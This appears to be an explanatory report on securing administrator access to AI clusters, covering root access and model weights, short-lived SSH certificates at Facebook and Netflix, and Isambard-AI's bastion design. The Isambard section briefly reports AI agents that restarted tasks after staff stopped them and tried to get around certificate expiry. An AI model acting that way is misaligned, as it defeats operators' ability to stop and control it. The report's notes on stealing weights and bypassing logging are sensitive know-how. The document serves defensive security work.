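# Administrator Access to AI Clusters: Bastions, Short-Lived Credentials and Approval for Privileged Operations

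## Why AI clusters need administrators, and what root access exposes

Administrator access to an AI cluster is permission to repair, configure and control the computers on which an organization trains or runs AI models. A cluster may have thousands of these computers, and some maintenance requires root access, which is full control of a machine's operating system, including its files, its memory and every program on it. That control extends to the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone with root access could copy the weights to run the model elsewhere or alter them to change how it behaves. An operator therefore has to let administrators in quickly when machines break, while ensuring that one person's login isn't enough to steal the model.

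### The parts of a cluster

*High-Performance Computing Security*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), divides a large cluster into four zones. The compute zone contains the machines that do the calculations, and the storage zone holds the data. Users and administrators enter through the access zone, the only one connected directly to outside networks. The management zone contains the servers that configure and supervise everything else. Later, more detailed NIST guidance (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) adapts 60 general security controls to such clusters, partly to protect AI models.

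A cluster that SK Telecom ran with four partners in 2025 gives a sense of the scale. Lablup, which supplied its scheduling software, described it in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The cluster had 63 machines, or nodes, each with eight GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training. Sixty nodes trained a model of 102 billion parameters, and three were spares. All of them shared one storage system, where the training job saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model and its training state) about every two and a quarter hours for most of the run.

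A scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, decides which program runs on which node. Kubernetes packages programs in units called pods. Its control plane, a set of management servers, starts, stops and moves the pods across the cluster. The AI company Reflection built its own scheduler on Kubernetes to train its Beam model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

A server's hardware includes a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller. It works separately from the operating system and gives administrators remote control even when the server is off, according to CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency. Administrators use it to change settings, check the health of the hardware and install firmware. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warns that attackers can control a server through the controller's firmware while bypassing traditional security tools.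 NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware and nine working exploits.

In June 2025, CISA listed a controller vulnerability as exploited in real attacks for the first time, according to *A Historic First* by the security firm Eclypsium. Eclypsium had disclosed the flaw that March. It let attackers bypass the controller's login check remotely, so an operator who protects only root logins leaves the controller in each machine exposed.

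### Work that still needs an administrator

Hardware failure is routine on large clusters. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, and the job had to recover 103 times, nearly five times a day. Each rack had spare nodes ready to take over, and the median time to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

Restarting a failed training job does not always fix the problem. According to *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering failed training jobs, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. Other failures require a reset, a repair or a replacement part. On the cluster that Lablup described, a contained memory error required only a job restart, but a failed link between GPUs required a GPU reset, and a GPU that had dropped off its internal connection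 required a reboot of the whole node. Resets, reboots and driver installations normally require root because they change the system that the training program runs on.

Software can also hold root access. Lablup's software isolated faulty nodes and restarted jobs automatically, and it succeeded in a third of the 12 episodes that the company analyzed in *From Detection to Recovery*. Manual recovery succeeded 12.5% of the time, though the sample is small.

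People remain hardest to replace when the cause of a failure is unknown. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a job on about 8,000 GPUs that restarted repeatedly with a generic timeout error, which gave no clue about which machine was faulty. Nodes can also slow down without producing an error. Because all the nodes in a training job wait for one another at each step, one slow node delays the rest. Operators of the SK Telecom cluster found such nodes only by noticing that some sessions ran slower than others.

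Storage caused that cluster's oddest fault. Tests on two to four nodes had shown no problem, but once the job grew to 60 nodes, loading the training data took more than eight hours when it should have taken minutes. Engineers found that large, orderly reads were reaching the storage system as many small, scattered ones. Changes to both the training program and the storage system cut the loading time to under eight minutes.

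Five organizations took part in running the cluster: SK Telecom as cloud operator, the model developer Upstage, Lablup, NVIDIA and the storage company VAST Data. As this mix shows, administrators can include cloud staff, vendors' engineers and contractors as well as the developer's own employees, and all of them may need to work on the same machines. On rented hardware, the developer's administrators often hold root inside a virtual machine while the cloud provider's staff control the physical host beneath it. Lablup credits the storage diagnosis to monitoring data that all five organizations could see, which suggests that some troubleshooting depends more on good measurements than on root access.

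### Why root exposes the weights

Encrypting stored weights protects them if someone steals a disk or copies a file without its key. It does much less against a person with root on a machine that is running the model. The machine has to obtain the key, decrypt the file and load the weights into memory, because its chips calculate with unencrypted numbers. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights are then unencrypted in the host's memory and on the connections between chips, where a sufficiently privileged party can read them.

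Root access normally grants that privilege. Ylonen, Turner and colleagues (2015), in *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, explain that someone who breaks into a root account can generally read, change or destroy the data of every account on the system, modify the operating system and install deeply hidden backdoors. A thief with root can read the memory of the program running the model, copy the decrypted file, or use the machine's own credentials to fetch the weights from storage. Anyone with access to the accelerators' memory can also potentially extract weights from it, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding the layout of weights in GPU memory.

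Large models are a little harder to steal. The training job on the SK Telecom cluster spread each copy of the model's state over ten nodes, so one node held about a tenth of it. Shared storage largely removes this obstacle, because checkpoints are saved there. The job saved 523 checkpoints over 55 days, and old checkpoint files were the main reason storage use grew by some 510 terabytes. Guo and colleagues note in the 2024 guide that in most such file systems, the operating system of each connected machine enforces the access rules. An administrator with root controls that operating system. Guo and colleagues add that root on one compute node may amount to root on every system in the cluster, depending on how the operator has configured it.

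A large model's weights can also fit on an ordinary external drive. Beam, for example, has 501.3 billion parameters, which take up about one terabyte at two bytes each. Reflection published Beam's weights, but a secret model of the same size would be no harder to carry. Its weights would also exist on many machines at once. While Reflection trained Beam by reinforcement learning, the machines running the model repeatedly pulled new weights from the training machines' memory and passed them to one another.

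An administrator can reach the same data without logging in to a node. Cluster-admin, the Kubernetes role that permits every action on a cluster, is in practice equivalent to root on its machines. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises administrators to use cluster-admin accounts only where they need them. It also warns that anyone who can run a "privileged" pod, one with few barriers between it and its node, can use it to gain access to that node. Another permission appears to be read-only but lets its holder run commands in every pod on a node, bypassing the audit log. An operator who counts only the people with root logins will miss people who hold these permissions.

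Confidential computing, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends for protecting model weights, uses hardware to keep them encrypted so that the host's operating system can't read them. A person with root access inside the protected virtual machine can still read them.

### SSH and the trouble with permanent keys

Administrators usually reach a Linux machine through Secure Shell (SSH), a protocol for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Many log in with a key pair instead of a password. The user generates the pair, keeps the private key secret, and has the public key added to a list of authorized keys on the server. At login, the user's computer proves that it holds the private key, and the server checks the proof against the public key. Many servers block direct logins as root, so administrators log in to an ordinary account and then raise their privileges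 with a tool such as sudo.

Public-key authentication proves that someone has the private key, but not who that person is. The server admits anyone who has the key, whether that is the administrator, a colleague with a copy or a thief who found it in a backup. The key also has no built-in expiry date, so after an administrator leaves the company, it keeps working on every server that still has the matching public key.

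Ylonen and colleagues found that many organizations did not know how many SSH keys opened their systems or who had copies. Some large enterprises had hundreds of thousands of keys, or even millions, for automated access alone, and a sizable percentage of these opened root or other sensitive accounts. Programs that log in without a human present usually keep the private key in an unencrypted file, so an intruder who takes over one server may find keys to others there. These findings date from 2015 and the numbers may have changed, but the weakness comes from the design of the keys and still applies wherever operators use them this way.

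Administrators can also use keys to bypass a company's access controls. Suppose a company requires all administrators to connect through a system that records what they do. An administrator could connect through it once, add a new public key to the server's list of authorized keys, and from then on log in directly with the matching private key, without being recorded. Ylonen and colleagues warn that an added key can go unnoticed for years because many organizations do not audit these lists. One remedy is to use SSH certificates, which carry an expiry time.

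### How operators limit access

A permanent key is one form of standing access, meaning privileges that an account holds even when its owner isn't using them. Operators can reduce standing access or limit the damage it can cause in several ways.

One way to protect administrator access is to route all administrator connections to the protected network through a bastion, a hardened machine that gives the operator a single place to check identities and block intruders. This works only if no other path exists, and a forgotten management controller or an open network port can provide one.

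Another approach is to limit how long privileges last. With a just-in-time grant, an administrator requests a privilege when a task requires it, and the grant expires automatically after a set period. Someone who steals the account at a random moment will then usually get no special privileges.

Multi-party approval requires at least one other authorized employee to consent to an action or a grant of access. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes an arrangement in which staff have no persistent access to critical systems and must ask a coworker for temporary access, giving a business reason.

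Session recording stores what an administrator typed and saw, or the commands that ran. It can deter abuse and help investigators afterward, but it does not stop abuse in progress unless somebody watches live. A recording kept on the same machine is less reliable because an administrator with root access can tamper with it.

These controls can fail, perhaps in the same outage that the administrator is trying to fix, so operators keep an emergency route around them, called break-glass access. They intend it to be used rarely, and they log and review each use. It has to be easy enough to use in a crisis, which also makes it attractive to an attacker.

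### The threats

Two kinds of administrator threaten the weights. A compromised administrator is an honest person whose account, device or credentials an attacker controls. A malicious administrator deliberately abuses access the employer properly granted. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) addresses both, presenting expiring grants and multi-party approval as ways to reduce the risk of "unauthorized internal access and employee account compromise."

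A control may work well against an outsider with stolen credentials but hardly at all against a malicious administrator, or the reverse. A key that expires after an hour is of little use to a thief who finds it the next day, but a malicious administrator can request another. Identity and device checks have the same limit, since the malicious administrator is an authorized person on an approved laptop. A second approver can obstruct both kinds of attacker, but only if they examine the request. An attacker with a stolen account can copy the wording of an ordinary repair ticket, while an insider may know which colleague approves everything, or may recruit one. Recordings deter an employee, who can be identified and fired, more than a foreign intruder using someone else's account.

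An attacker can also bypass administrators by breaching the access tool. A bastion, a certificate authority (the service that signs SSH certificates) or an approval system must be able to access the machines it protects or authorize others to do so. An attacker who takes over one of these tools can issue valid credentials or approve a request without deceiving any employee. The machines will accept these credentials and approvals as legitimate, and the logs may show only a normal login. Moving every administrator behind one gateway removes many scattered weaknesses but makes the gateway a much more valuable target.

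## Facebook and Netflix: replacing static SSH keys with short-lived certificates

Facebook and Netflix both stopped relying on permanent SSH keys to let engineers into their servers, and described their new systems publicly in 2016. Each company set up a certificate authority (CA), a service whose signing key all the company's servers trust. When an engineer needs access, the CA issues an SSH certificate by signing the engineer's public key together with a list of permissions and an expiry time. Unlike a permanent key, the certificate expires by itself. The method suits any large group of Linux machines, including those that hold model weights, although neither company designed its system for AI clusters.

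### The problems at Facebook and Netflix

Facebook had thousands of engineers and thousands of servers. Companies of that size often run a central login service that each server checks before admitting anyone. Facebook's *Scalable and secure access with SSH* warns that if such a service fails, engineers may be unable to log in to repair it. Permanent keys avoid that dependency, but Facebook would have had to maintain a list of every engineer's public key on every server, and unknown keys tend to accumulate in such lists. With certificates, a server needs only the certificate authority's public key and can check each login without contacting a central service.

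Firewalls at Facebook blocked direct SSH connections to production machines, so engineers had to go through a bastion. The bastion accepted connections only from trusted networks and required two-factor authentication. It then obtained a certificate from the CA, and the engineer used the certificate to connect to production machines, most often as root. Many engineers shared the root account, but each server's log recorded whose certificate had opened the session. The servers sent their logs in real time to a central system, where an engineer with root on one machine could not alter them.

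Facebook's bastions still checked engineers against a central directory. If the directory failed, engineers could have been locked out of the bastions, even though the production servers no longer depended on it and would still have accepted their certificates.

Netflix worried more about stolen keys. *How Netflix Gives All Its Engineers SSH Access* (Lewis, 2016) describes ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange that was hacked three times in a month. After an insider stole funds, the company changed all its keys and rebuilt its systems with a new cloud provider, but thieves got in again. A stolen SSH key and a hidden backdoor had made the later thefts possible, and the server logs were gone.

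Netflix also wanted to keep giving all its engineers access to production machines. Its security team preferred to audit logins and raise alerts afterward rather than make engineers wait for permission. The system it built therefore limits the damage from a lost credential and makes logins traceable, but does little to stop an engineer from deliberately misusing access. Netflix open-sourced the CA at the center of this system in May 2016 under the name BLESS (Bastion's Lambda Ephemeral SSH Service).

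### What an SSH certificate contains

OpenSSH, the standard SSH software on Linux, has supported certificates since 2010. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes the fields in a certificate. The table lists the main ones, with values from a sample certificate in Lewis's slides.

| Field | What it contains | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | The key whose private half the user must have | An RSA key |
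| Role | Whether the certificate identifies a user or a server | User |
| Identifier | Free text for the server's log | Any text the company chooses |
| Serial number | A number for tracking or revoking the certificate | 0 |
| Principals | The account names or groups the certificate is good for | One account name |
| Validity | Start and end times | 14:30 to 14:34 on May 19, 2016 |
| Critical options | Restrictions that the server must enforce | One source address and one permitted command |
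| Extensions | Features that the user may turn on | An interactive terminal, port forwarding and others |
| Signature | The CA's signature over all the other fields | An RSA signature |

To get a certificate, the user's side generates a key pair and sends only the public key to the CA. Facebook's CA ran its security checks, signed the key and returned the certificate. The certificate need not be secret because it is useless without the matching private key. Its owner cannot extend it, because changing any field would invalidate the signature.

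At login, the server first verifies that a CA it trusts signed the certificate. Miller's draft then requires it to check that the certificate is well formed, that its role is correct, that the current time falls between the start and end times, and that at least one principal is acceptable. The server also enforces the critical options and must reject any certificate with one it doesn't recognize. As with an ordinary key, the user's computer must prove that it holds the private key.

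Principals let an operator divide a network into zones. In an example from Facebook, a web server accepts root logins from certificates with the principal "zone-webservers" or "root-everywhere," so an engineer whose certificate lists only "zone-databases" can't log in as root. An AI company could similarly separate the compute nodes from the storage servers that hold checkpoints. The separation would be weak if root on a compute node already gave access to the files on those servers.

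SSH certificates are short-lived only if the operator configures the CA to issue them that way. The format includes a special end-time value that means the certificate never expires, and a CA that issued such certificates would recreate much of the trouble with permanent keys.

Servers can have certificates too. An administrator's SSH program normally stores each server's public key and compares it at the next connection. On the first connection it has no stored key to compare, so the administrator must accept the key on trust, which gives an attacker a chance to impersonate the server. With a host certificate, the CA signs the server's public key and name, and the SSH program checks both. This matters on clusters that often replace faulty nodes, because administrators who see a warning for every new machine may learn to ignore the warnings.

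### One login at Netflix

Payne (2017), in *BLESS*, traced a login from the engineer's computer to the log entry. With the sign-on details from Lewis, it goes as follows:

1. The engineer connects to the bastion, which verifies the engineer's identity through the company's single sign-on system and a second factor.
2. A tool on the bastion works out who the engineer is and which application and machine the engineer wants to reach.
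3. Other programs on the bastion generate a new key pair, confirm which user is making the request and obtain temporary credentials for calling BLESS.
4. The bastion sends the public key to BLESS, a small program on Amazon's Lambda service, which runs code only when something calls it.
5. BLESS uses Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS) to unlock the CA's private key.
6. BLESS signs the certificate, logs the request and its result, and returns the certificate to the bastion.
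7. The bastion uses the certificate to log in to the target machine, which validates it and writes an entry in its own log. The machine then forwards the entry to a central log server.

In a sample entry from June 2017, an engineer logged in at 00:20:55 with a certificate that expired at 00:25:53, just under five minutes later. The entry recorded the engineer's name, the source address, the command, the certificate request number and the CA's name. For a login with an ordinary key, Payne's slides show only the account on the target machine, the source address and the key's fingerprint. An investigator would have to find out whose key it was and whether anyone else had a copy.

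KMS protects the CA's private key only indirectly. According to the documentation for Netflix's *BLESS*, the key sits in a password-protected file and KMS encrypts the password. BLESS has to unlock the key in its own memory to sign anything, so someone who could change its code could copy the key. Netflix therefore advised running BLESS in a separate AWS account that few people could access.

The bastion also needs strong protection. An operator can stop other machines from requesting certificates by giving only the bastion permission to call BLESS. However, the sample program for calling BLESS puts the engineer's name in the request. Unless BLESS verifies that name separately, an attacker who controls the bastion could probably request certificates in any engineer's name.

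### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose a thief copies an administrator's private key, along with the certificate if there is one. Nobody notices the theft, which is equally likely at any moment in the credential's life. One company replaces its plain keys every two years, another issues eight-hour certificates, and a third issues five-minute certificates.

On average, half of the credential's life remains when the thief takes it. If the thief waits before using it, the chance that it still works falls linearly with the wait, from 100% with no delay to zero when the wait equals the credential's full lifetime.

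| Credential | Average time left | Chance it works an hour later | Chance it works a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year key | 1 year | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Eight-hour certificate | 4 hours | 88% | 0% |
| Five-minute certificate | 2.5 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Replacing the two-year key with the eight-hour certificate cuts the average time a stolen credential remains valid by a factor of 2,190, and shortening the certificate's life to five minutes cuts it by a further factor of 96. Either certificate would almost certainly have expired by the time a thief found it in an old backup or bought it from someone else.

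Five-minute certificates also make it less likely that a thief who copies the disk at a random moment will find a valid one. An administrator who logs in ten times a day has a valid certificate for at most 50 minutes, about 3.5% of the day. With one eight-hour certificate per working day, it would be a third of the day.

These figures overstate the protection against a thief who is already watching the machine. Such a thief can copy the certificate as soon as it arrives and have a program use it within seconds. Restricting the certificate to one source address, as in Lewis's sample, helps because the thief then also has to connect from the bastion.

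### Expiry does not close an open session

The server checks a certificate's expiry time when the user logs in, and Lewis stated in the Netflix slides that sessions stay open after their certificates expire. Netflix relied on this so that engineers could log in with a five-minute certificate and then work for as long as they needed. BLESS issued a new certificate for each login, so each one had to last only long enough for the server to accept it.

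The OpenSSH documentation is consistent with this. According to OpenBSD's *sshd*, the manual for the OpenSSH server, a session ends when the user's program has finished and all forwarded connections have closed. The manual also defines an expiry setting for ordinary keys as the time after which the server will not accept the key. That wording covers new logins and does not mention disconnecting someone already logged in.

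This difference matters for model weights. Copying a one-terabyte model, roughly the size of Beam, takes a little over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. A thief could log in during the fourth minute of a five-minute certificate and finish copying long after the certificate expired. An operator who wants access to end on time must also set a maximum session length or have another system disconnect the user.

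An intruder with root can also use an open session to add a static key to the server's authorized list. If the server still accepts static keys, the intruder can return later without a certificate.

### Revoking a certificate early

An operator sometimes needs to revoke a certificate before it expires, for example because an administrator has lost a laptop or left the company. Miller's draft recommends that SSH programs support revocation but leaves the method to each program. It could be as simple as a list of forbidden serial numbers. OpenSSH uses a file called a key revocation list, which an administrator can create and update with OpenBSD's *ssh-keygen*. Each server checks this file before accepting a login.

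The operator must deliver an updated revocation list to every server, and Linux Identity, a website about Linux logins, counts the delay among the pitfalls of SSH certificates. If a new list takes 15 minutes to reach all the servers, it is useful against an eight-hour certificate, but a five-minute one will already have expired. Very short lifetimes therefore largely replace revocation. Like expiry, a revocation list affects new logins and does not by itself end an existing session.

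Revocation also depends on good records. Facebook advised CA operators to track every certificate they issue and give each one a unique serial number. Without these, an operator who learns of a theft may not know which certificate to block and, as a last resort, would have to replace the CA's key. Netflix's sample certificates all had the serial number 0, so its investigators would have had to identify a login by the request number in the identifier field. Netflix's certificates lasted only about five minutes, so it had less need to revoke them individually.

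### Stolen signing keys, compromised laptops and outages

Theft of the CA's private key is the worst failure for this design. A thief can sign certificates that never expire for any user and any principal, including root, and every server that trusts the CA will accept them. Miller recommends isolating the key in a separate signing service, storing it in dedicated security hardware, or keeping it offline except when the operator needs it.

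To recover from the theft of a CA's private key, the operator must remove the matching public key from every server. Netflix advised preparing for this by listing several CA public keys on each server in advance and keeping the spare private keys offline. The operator can then switch to a spare immediately, but the stolen key still grants access to any server that hasn't removed the old public key. Each spare can also grant access to every server, so it needs the same protection as the active key.

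A forged certificate would not appear in the CA's records. Netflix collected certificate requests, login attempts and session logs for its security team, according to Lewis. An operator with these records can look for logins that have no matching request, which would be strong evidence of a stolen signing key. This works only if the attacker can't also change the logs.

An attacker who controls an administrator's laptop has an easier route, because the attacker's requests look like the administrator's and the CA will issue certificates for them. Facebook kept SSH certificates off laptops because it could not control everything employees ran on them. Its engineers' private keys for production stayed on the bastions, so malware on a laptop couldn't simply copy them. The malware could still wait for the engineer to log in to the bastion and send commands through that connection.

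Other companies accepted more risk on the laptop. Payne noted that Lyft, the ride-hailing company, used BLESS with a program that ran on laptops. One such program requests a certificate automatically whenever the user needs one, according to its documentation on pkg.go.dev. This is convenient for administrators, but malware running under the same account may be able to trigger the same request.

Two-factor authentication can interrupt this attack if the administrator must approve each login. Lewis listed confirming that the user intended to log in as one of its purposes. But Netflix let engineers reuse an existing SSH connection to reduce the number of prompts, and malware could also reuse that connection.

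A malicious administrator can keep requesting new certificates, but the principals still limit which machines that person can enter, and the logs contain a name. Neither would stop an administrator whose job includes root access on the machines that hold the weights.

Servers don't need to contact the CA to check a certificate. Misframe's *Signed SSH certificates* (2017), an engineer's account of adopting a basic version of Facebook's design, explains that each machine checks the signature and a local revocation list itself. If the CA goes down, administrators with valid certificates can therefore keep logging in, but nobody can get a new certificate.

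The shorter the certificate lifetime, the sooner a CA outage prevents administrators from logging in. If the CA fails at 9:00, all five-minute certificates will have expired by 9:05. An administrator who received an eight-hour certificate at 8:00 can still log in until 16:00, by which time somebody may have fixed the CA. An operator who shortens the lifetime to limit the use of stolen certificates therefore needs a more reliable CA.

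Netflix built BLESS only on Amazon's services so that it would not depend on Netflix's own systems, which engineers might need SSH to repair. It also recommended deploying BLESS in every Amazon region that needed it. If BLESS failed, someone with access to an offline CA key could in principle sign an emergency certificate by hand, as a form of break-glass access.

### Newer tools and leftover keys

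Netflix no longer maintains BLESS. In its archive notice, Netflix cited the growing number of other SSH certificate tools and better SSH access management from Amazon. The project's code last changed in August 2024.

Use of the certificate format has continued to spread. PuTTY, a popular SSH program for Windows, added support in 2022, according to Miller, and Google used the format to build HIBA, a system for centrally controlling who may log in to a group of machines. In June 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force was still standardizing the format. Some operators have gone further and removed SSH from their servers.

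One newer approach needs no separate CA. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare open sources OPKSSH to bring Single Sign-On to SSH* (2025) reported that in March 2025 Cloudflare released the code of OPKSSH, a tool that lets people log in over SSH with their single sign-on account. When someone signs in, the identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, normally issues a signed token that confirms the person's email address but does not include a public key, so the token can't secure an SSH connection by itself.

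OPKSSH lets users log in over SSH by signing in with an identity provider, as Heilman explains in *Open-sourcing OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH)*. The user runs a login command, which generates a new key pair and opens the provider's sign-in page in a browser. The provider returns a token bound to the new public key. OPKSSH places this token in an extension field of an SSH certificate, so unmodified SSH programs can send it to the server. A program on the server then checks that the provider signed the token, that it hasn't expired and that its public key matches the one securing the connection. Finally, it checks that the user's email address is on the server's list of permitted users.

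This removes the CA's signing key as a target but makes the identity provider more important. An attacker who takes over the provider, or an administrator's account there, could obtain a valid token. The keys also expire after 24 hours by default, far longer than the few minutes in Netflix's examples. The private key is stored in a folder on the user's computer, whereas Facebook had deliberately avoided keeping such keys on laptops. But a list of email addresses is much easier to review than one of public keys, because an operator can see at once whether it includes someone who has left.

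None of these tools automatically removes the old keys. After an operator configures a server to trust a CA, the server can keep accepting the keys in its authorized lists until someone deletes them or disables logins that use them. Heilman quotes Tatu Ylonen, the inventor of SSH, who found that even security-conscious organizations often had many times more obsolete authorized keys than employees, and that in many organizations about 10% of the authorized keys gave root or administrator access. These findings do not show how many organizations still rely on static keys, and they are weak evidence about organizations that have since adopted certificates.

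To finish moving to certificates, an operator has to find the programs that still log in with permanent keys, give them certificates or another form of access, and then turn off authorized keys on every server. Automated jobs are likely to be the hardest part because many run with no one present to sign in. If the operator skips them, a thief with one of their old keys can still log in without a certificate.

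## Isambard-AI: a national AI supercomputer behind a bastion

Isambard-AI is the UK's national supercomputer for AI research. It is operated by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), part of the University of Bristol. BriCS issues short-lived SSH certificates to users, as Facebook and Netflix did for their engineers, but it has to admit thousands of people who work for other organizations. The system's designers published its access design in 2024, in enough detail to follow a connection from the identity check to the machine.

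The main part of the system opened in summer 2025, with 5,280 GPUs in 1,320 nodes. A year later, *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026) reported about 3,800 users on some 850 projects. The BriCS team has around 35 people, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, so there are more than 100 users for each team member. The users include the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that studies the risks of AI models. One early project trained a language model for Welsh and other British languages, so the system holds model weights as well as research data. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a paper on the system's design, says it needs protection against "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage."

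*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) divides the service into zones, following NIST's 2024 guide. The access zone contains the user portal and the certificate authority. Researchers work in the computing zone, and administrators run the system from a separate management zone.

### How a researcher logs in

BriCS did not want to hold passwords or permanent keys for its users, so it relies on their own institutions to identify them. MyAccessID, a login service that connects universities, passes the request to the right one. The setup guide from MyAccessID and the diagrams of Alam and colleagues give the following sequence:

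1. The researcher runs Clifton, a program on their own computer, which asks BriCS's certificate authority, Conch, for an SSH certificate.
2. Conch sends the researcher's browser to Keycloak, an identity broker that hands logins over to outside identity providers.
3. The researcher chooses MyAccessID and logs in on their university's page. MyAccessID returns their name and email address to Keycloak.
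4. Keycloak looks the person up in Waldur, BriCS's record of projects and their members, and refuses anyone who belongs to no project.
5. The researcher approves the request. Conch signs their public key and returns the certificate.
6. The researcher's SSH program connects through the bastion to a login node, a shared machine for preparing work. The scheduler then runs the work on the compute nodes.

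The university confirms who the person is, and BriCS decides what they may use. If a university closes someone's account, that person can no longer get a certificate through it, even if nobody tells BriCS. The drawback is that BriCS depends on the login security of every institution it accepts.

In the April 2024 design, the certificate authority queried Waldur directly. BriCS has since put Keycloak between them and added other identity providers. AISI's staff now log in through their own account system, which runs on Okta, a commercial identity service. BriCS creates accounts by hand in AWS for people with no suitable institution.

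The certificate lasts 12 hours, according to *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS). Its expiry does not close an open session, so BriCS bans sessions that keep running on a login node after the user disconnects, which would keep the user logged in indefinitely without a new certificate. The command shell also closes after 24 hours without input. A script that typed something once a day could presumably keep it open, so the ban still depends on staff finding such sessions.

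The ban explicitly covers AI agents that try to get around certificate expiry. Gilham and colleagues report that agents have already strained login nodes by running hundreds of copies of a command that lists running programs, with a record of 477, and that some agents restarted their tasks as soon as staff stopped them. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing now tells users not to run agents on login nodes or give them private keys. The bastion correctly admitted these users, but it can't control what they or their agents do afterward.

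### How administrators reach the management network

Administrators reach the management network by a route that Williams and Alam (2024), in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, called "completely separate" from the researchers' route. An administrator first joins a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted network that runs over the internet. Tailscale, a commercial service built on the WireGuard protocol, provides the VPN, and AWS's identity service checks the administrator's account and second factor. The administrator then connects by SSH over the VPN to an "admin access node," and from there to an admin node in the management zone.

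| | Researcher | Administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Usually from their own institution | A separate admin account in AWS |
| Basis for access | Project membership | A role that BriCS assigns |
| Entrance | The users' bastion | The VPN, then the admin access node |
| SSH credential | A 12-hour certificate | Not published |
| Destination | A login node | An admin node in the management zone |

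Williams and Alam wrote in April 2024 that administrators would "possibly" use certificates too, but the diagrams that Alam and colleagues presented that November show a certificate only on the researchers' route.

According to the Isambard Team's *New Starter Guide* for new BriCS staff, each administrator gets an account unconnected to their university account and two YubiKeys, small hardware keys that serve as the second factor, one of them a backup. BriCS adds and removes permissions as the person moves from project to project. Access that lasts as long as a project is closer to standing access than to a just-in-time grant. Williams and Alam did list "short-lived access for admins" among their security measures, but they didn't say how long it lasts or whether anyone has to approve it.

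Because the routes are separate, a flaw in the bastion that thousands of researchers use does not by itself give an attacker access to the management network. If MyAccessID fails, many researchers can't log in, but administrators can still get in to make repairs.

The routes share some components, however. One Keycloak server, divided into sections called realms, handles logins for both researchers and staff. Researchers and administrators log in to the user-facing services through the same realm, and the BriCS team's internal services have a different one. A privileged "master" realm can create and manage all the others. BriCS restricts it tightly, because someone who took it over could change who counts as an administrator on BriCS's internal web services. The November 2024 diagrams also show an identity broker on the administrators' route, so the damage might extend to the VPN.

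### Gateways that forward and gateways that decrypt

A bastion can handle an SSH connection in two ways. A forwarding gateway passes on encrypted data that it can't read. OpenSSH provides this through its ProxyJump feature. The user's SSH program logs in to the bastion, requests a channel to the internal machine, and starts a second SSH connection with that machine inside the channel. The user's program and the internal machine agree on encryption keys that the bastion doesn't have.

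A terminating gateway ends the user's encrypted connection, decrypts the traffic and may inspect or record it. It then opens its own connection to the internal machine with a credential it holds or can request. Facebook's bastions worked broadly this way, since engineers logged in to the bastion and the keys for the production machines stayed there.

| | Forwarding gateway | Terminating gateway |
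|---|---|---|
| What it can log | User, source, destination, times and amount of data | The same, plus commands, output and copied files |
| Secrets it holds | The key that identifies it to users | That key, credentials for internal machines, and anything users type or display |
| What an attacker gains by taking it over | Connection records, a place from which to attack internal machines, and the power to cut users off | All of that, plus the power to read and alter sessions and start new ones in users' names |

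Isambard-AI's bastion for researchers probably forwards connections, because a single SSH command takes the user to a login node while the private key stays on the user's own computer. An earlier Isambard system's bastion definitely did, because its instructions, GW4 Isambard's *Connecting to Isambard*, had users run a small relay program on it.

Those instructions also undid part of the protection by turning on agent forwarding for every server the user connected to, inside Isambard or not. Agent forwarding lets a remote machine authenticate to other servers with the private keys on the user's computer. Anyone with root on the remote machine can't copy the keys, but can use them to log in elsewhere while the user stays connected. This gave an attacker on that machine much of the access that a terminating gateway would have given them, without the session recording that such a gateway offers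 defenders.

Forwarding also relies on users to verify the internal machine's identity. An attacker who controls the bastion could send the connection to a fake login node, and the user's SSH program would warn of an unknown or changed key. BriCS publishes its machines' key fingerprints so that users can compare them, but many people probably accept the warning without checking. Host certificates would let the SSH program check the machine's identity automatically.

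There is a good case for treating administrators and researchers differently on a cluster with secret weights. Researchers are numerous and their data may be confidential, so a gateway that can't read their work is less of a risk. Full recording is more valuable for administrators, who are few and can do far more harm, and someone who has root only on the cluster can't reach a recording kept on the gateway. The drawback is that a recording gateway holds credentials for the most sensitive machines, and attackers have breached a commercial product of this kind, from BeyondTrust, to reach its customers. But even a gateway that only forwards traffic can count bytes. Administrators mostly send typed commands, so a terabyte leaving through their gateway should stand out.

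BriCS's diagrams show administrators stopping at the admin access node but not whether their encrypted connection ends there.

### Identity-aware proxies and device checks

A classic bastion controls entry to a network. Someone who gets past it can try to connect to every machine the firewall lets the bastion reach, and only those machines' own login checks can stop them. An identity-aware proxy instead controls each connection to each service. It verifies the user's identity with an identity provider, may check the user's device, and forwards the connection only if the user is allowed to use that service, without giving them general access to the internal network.

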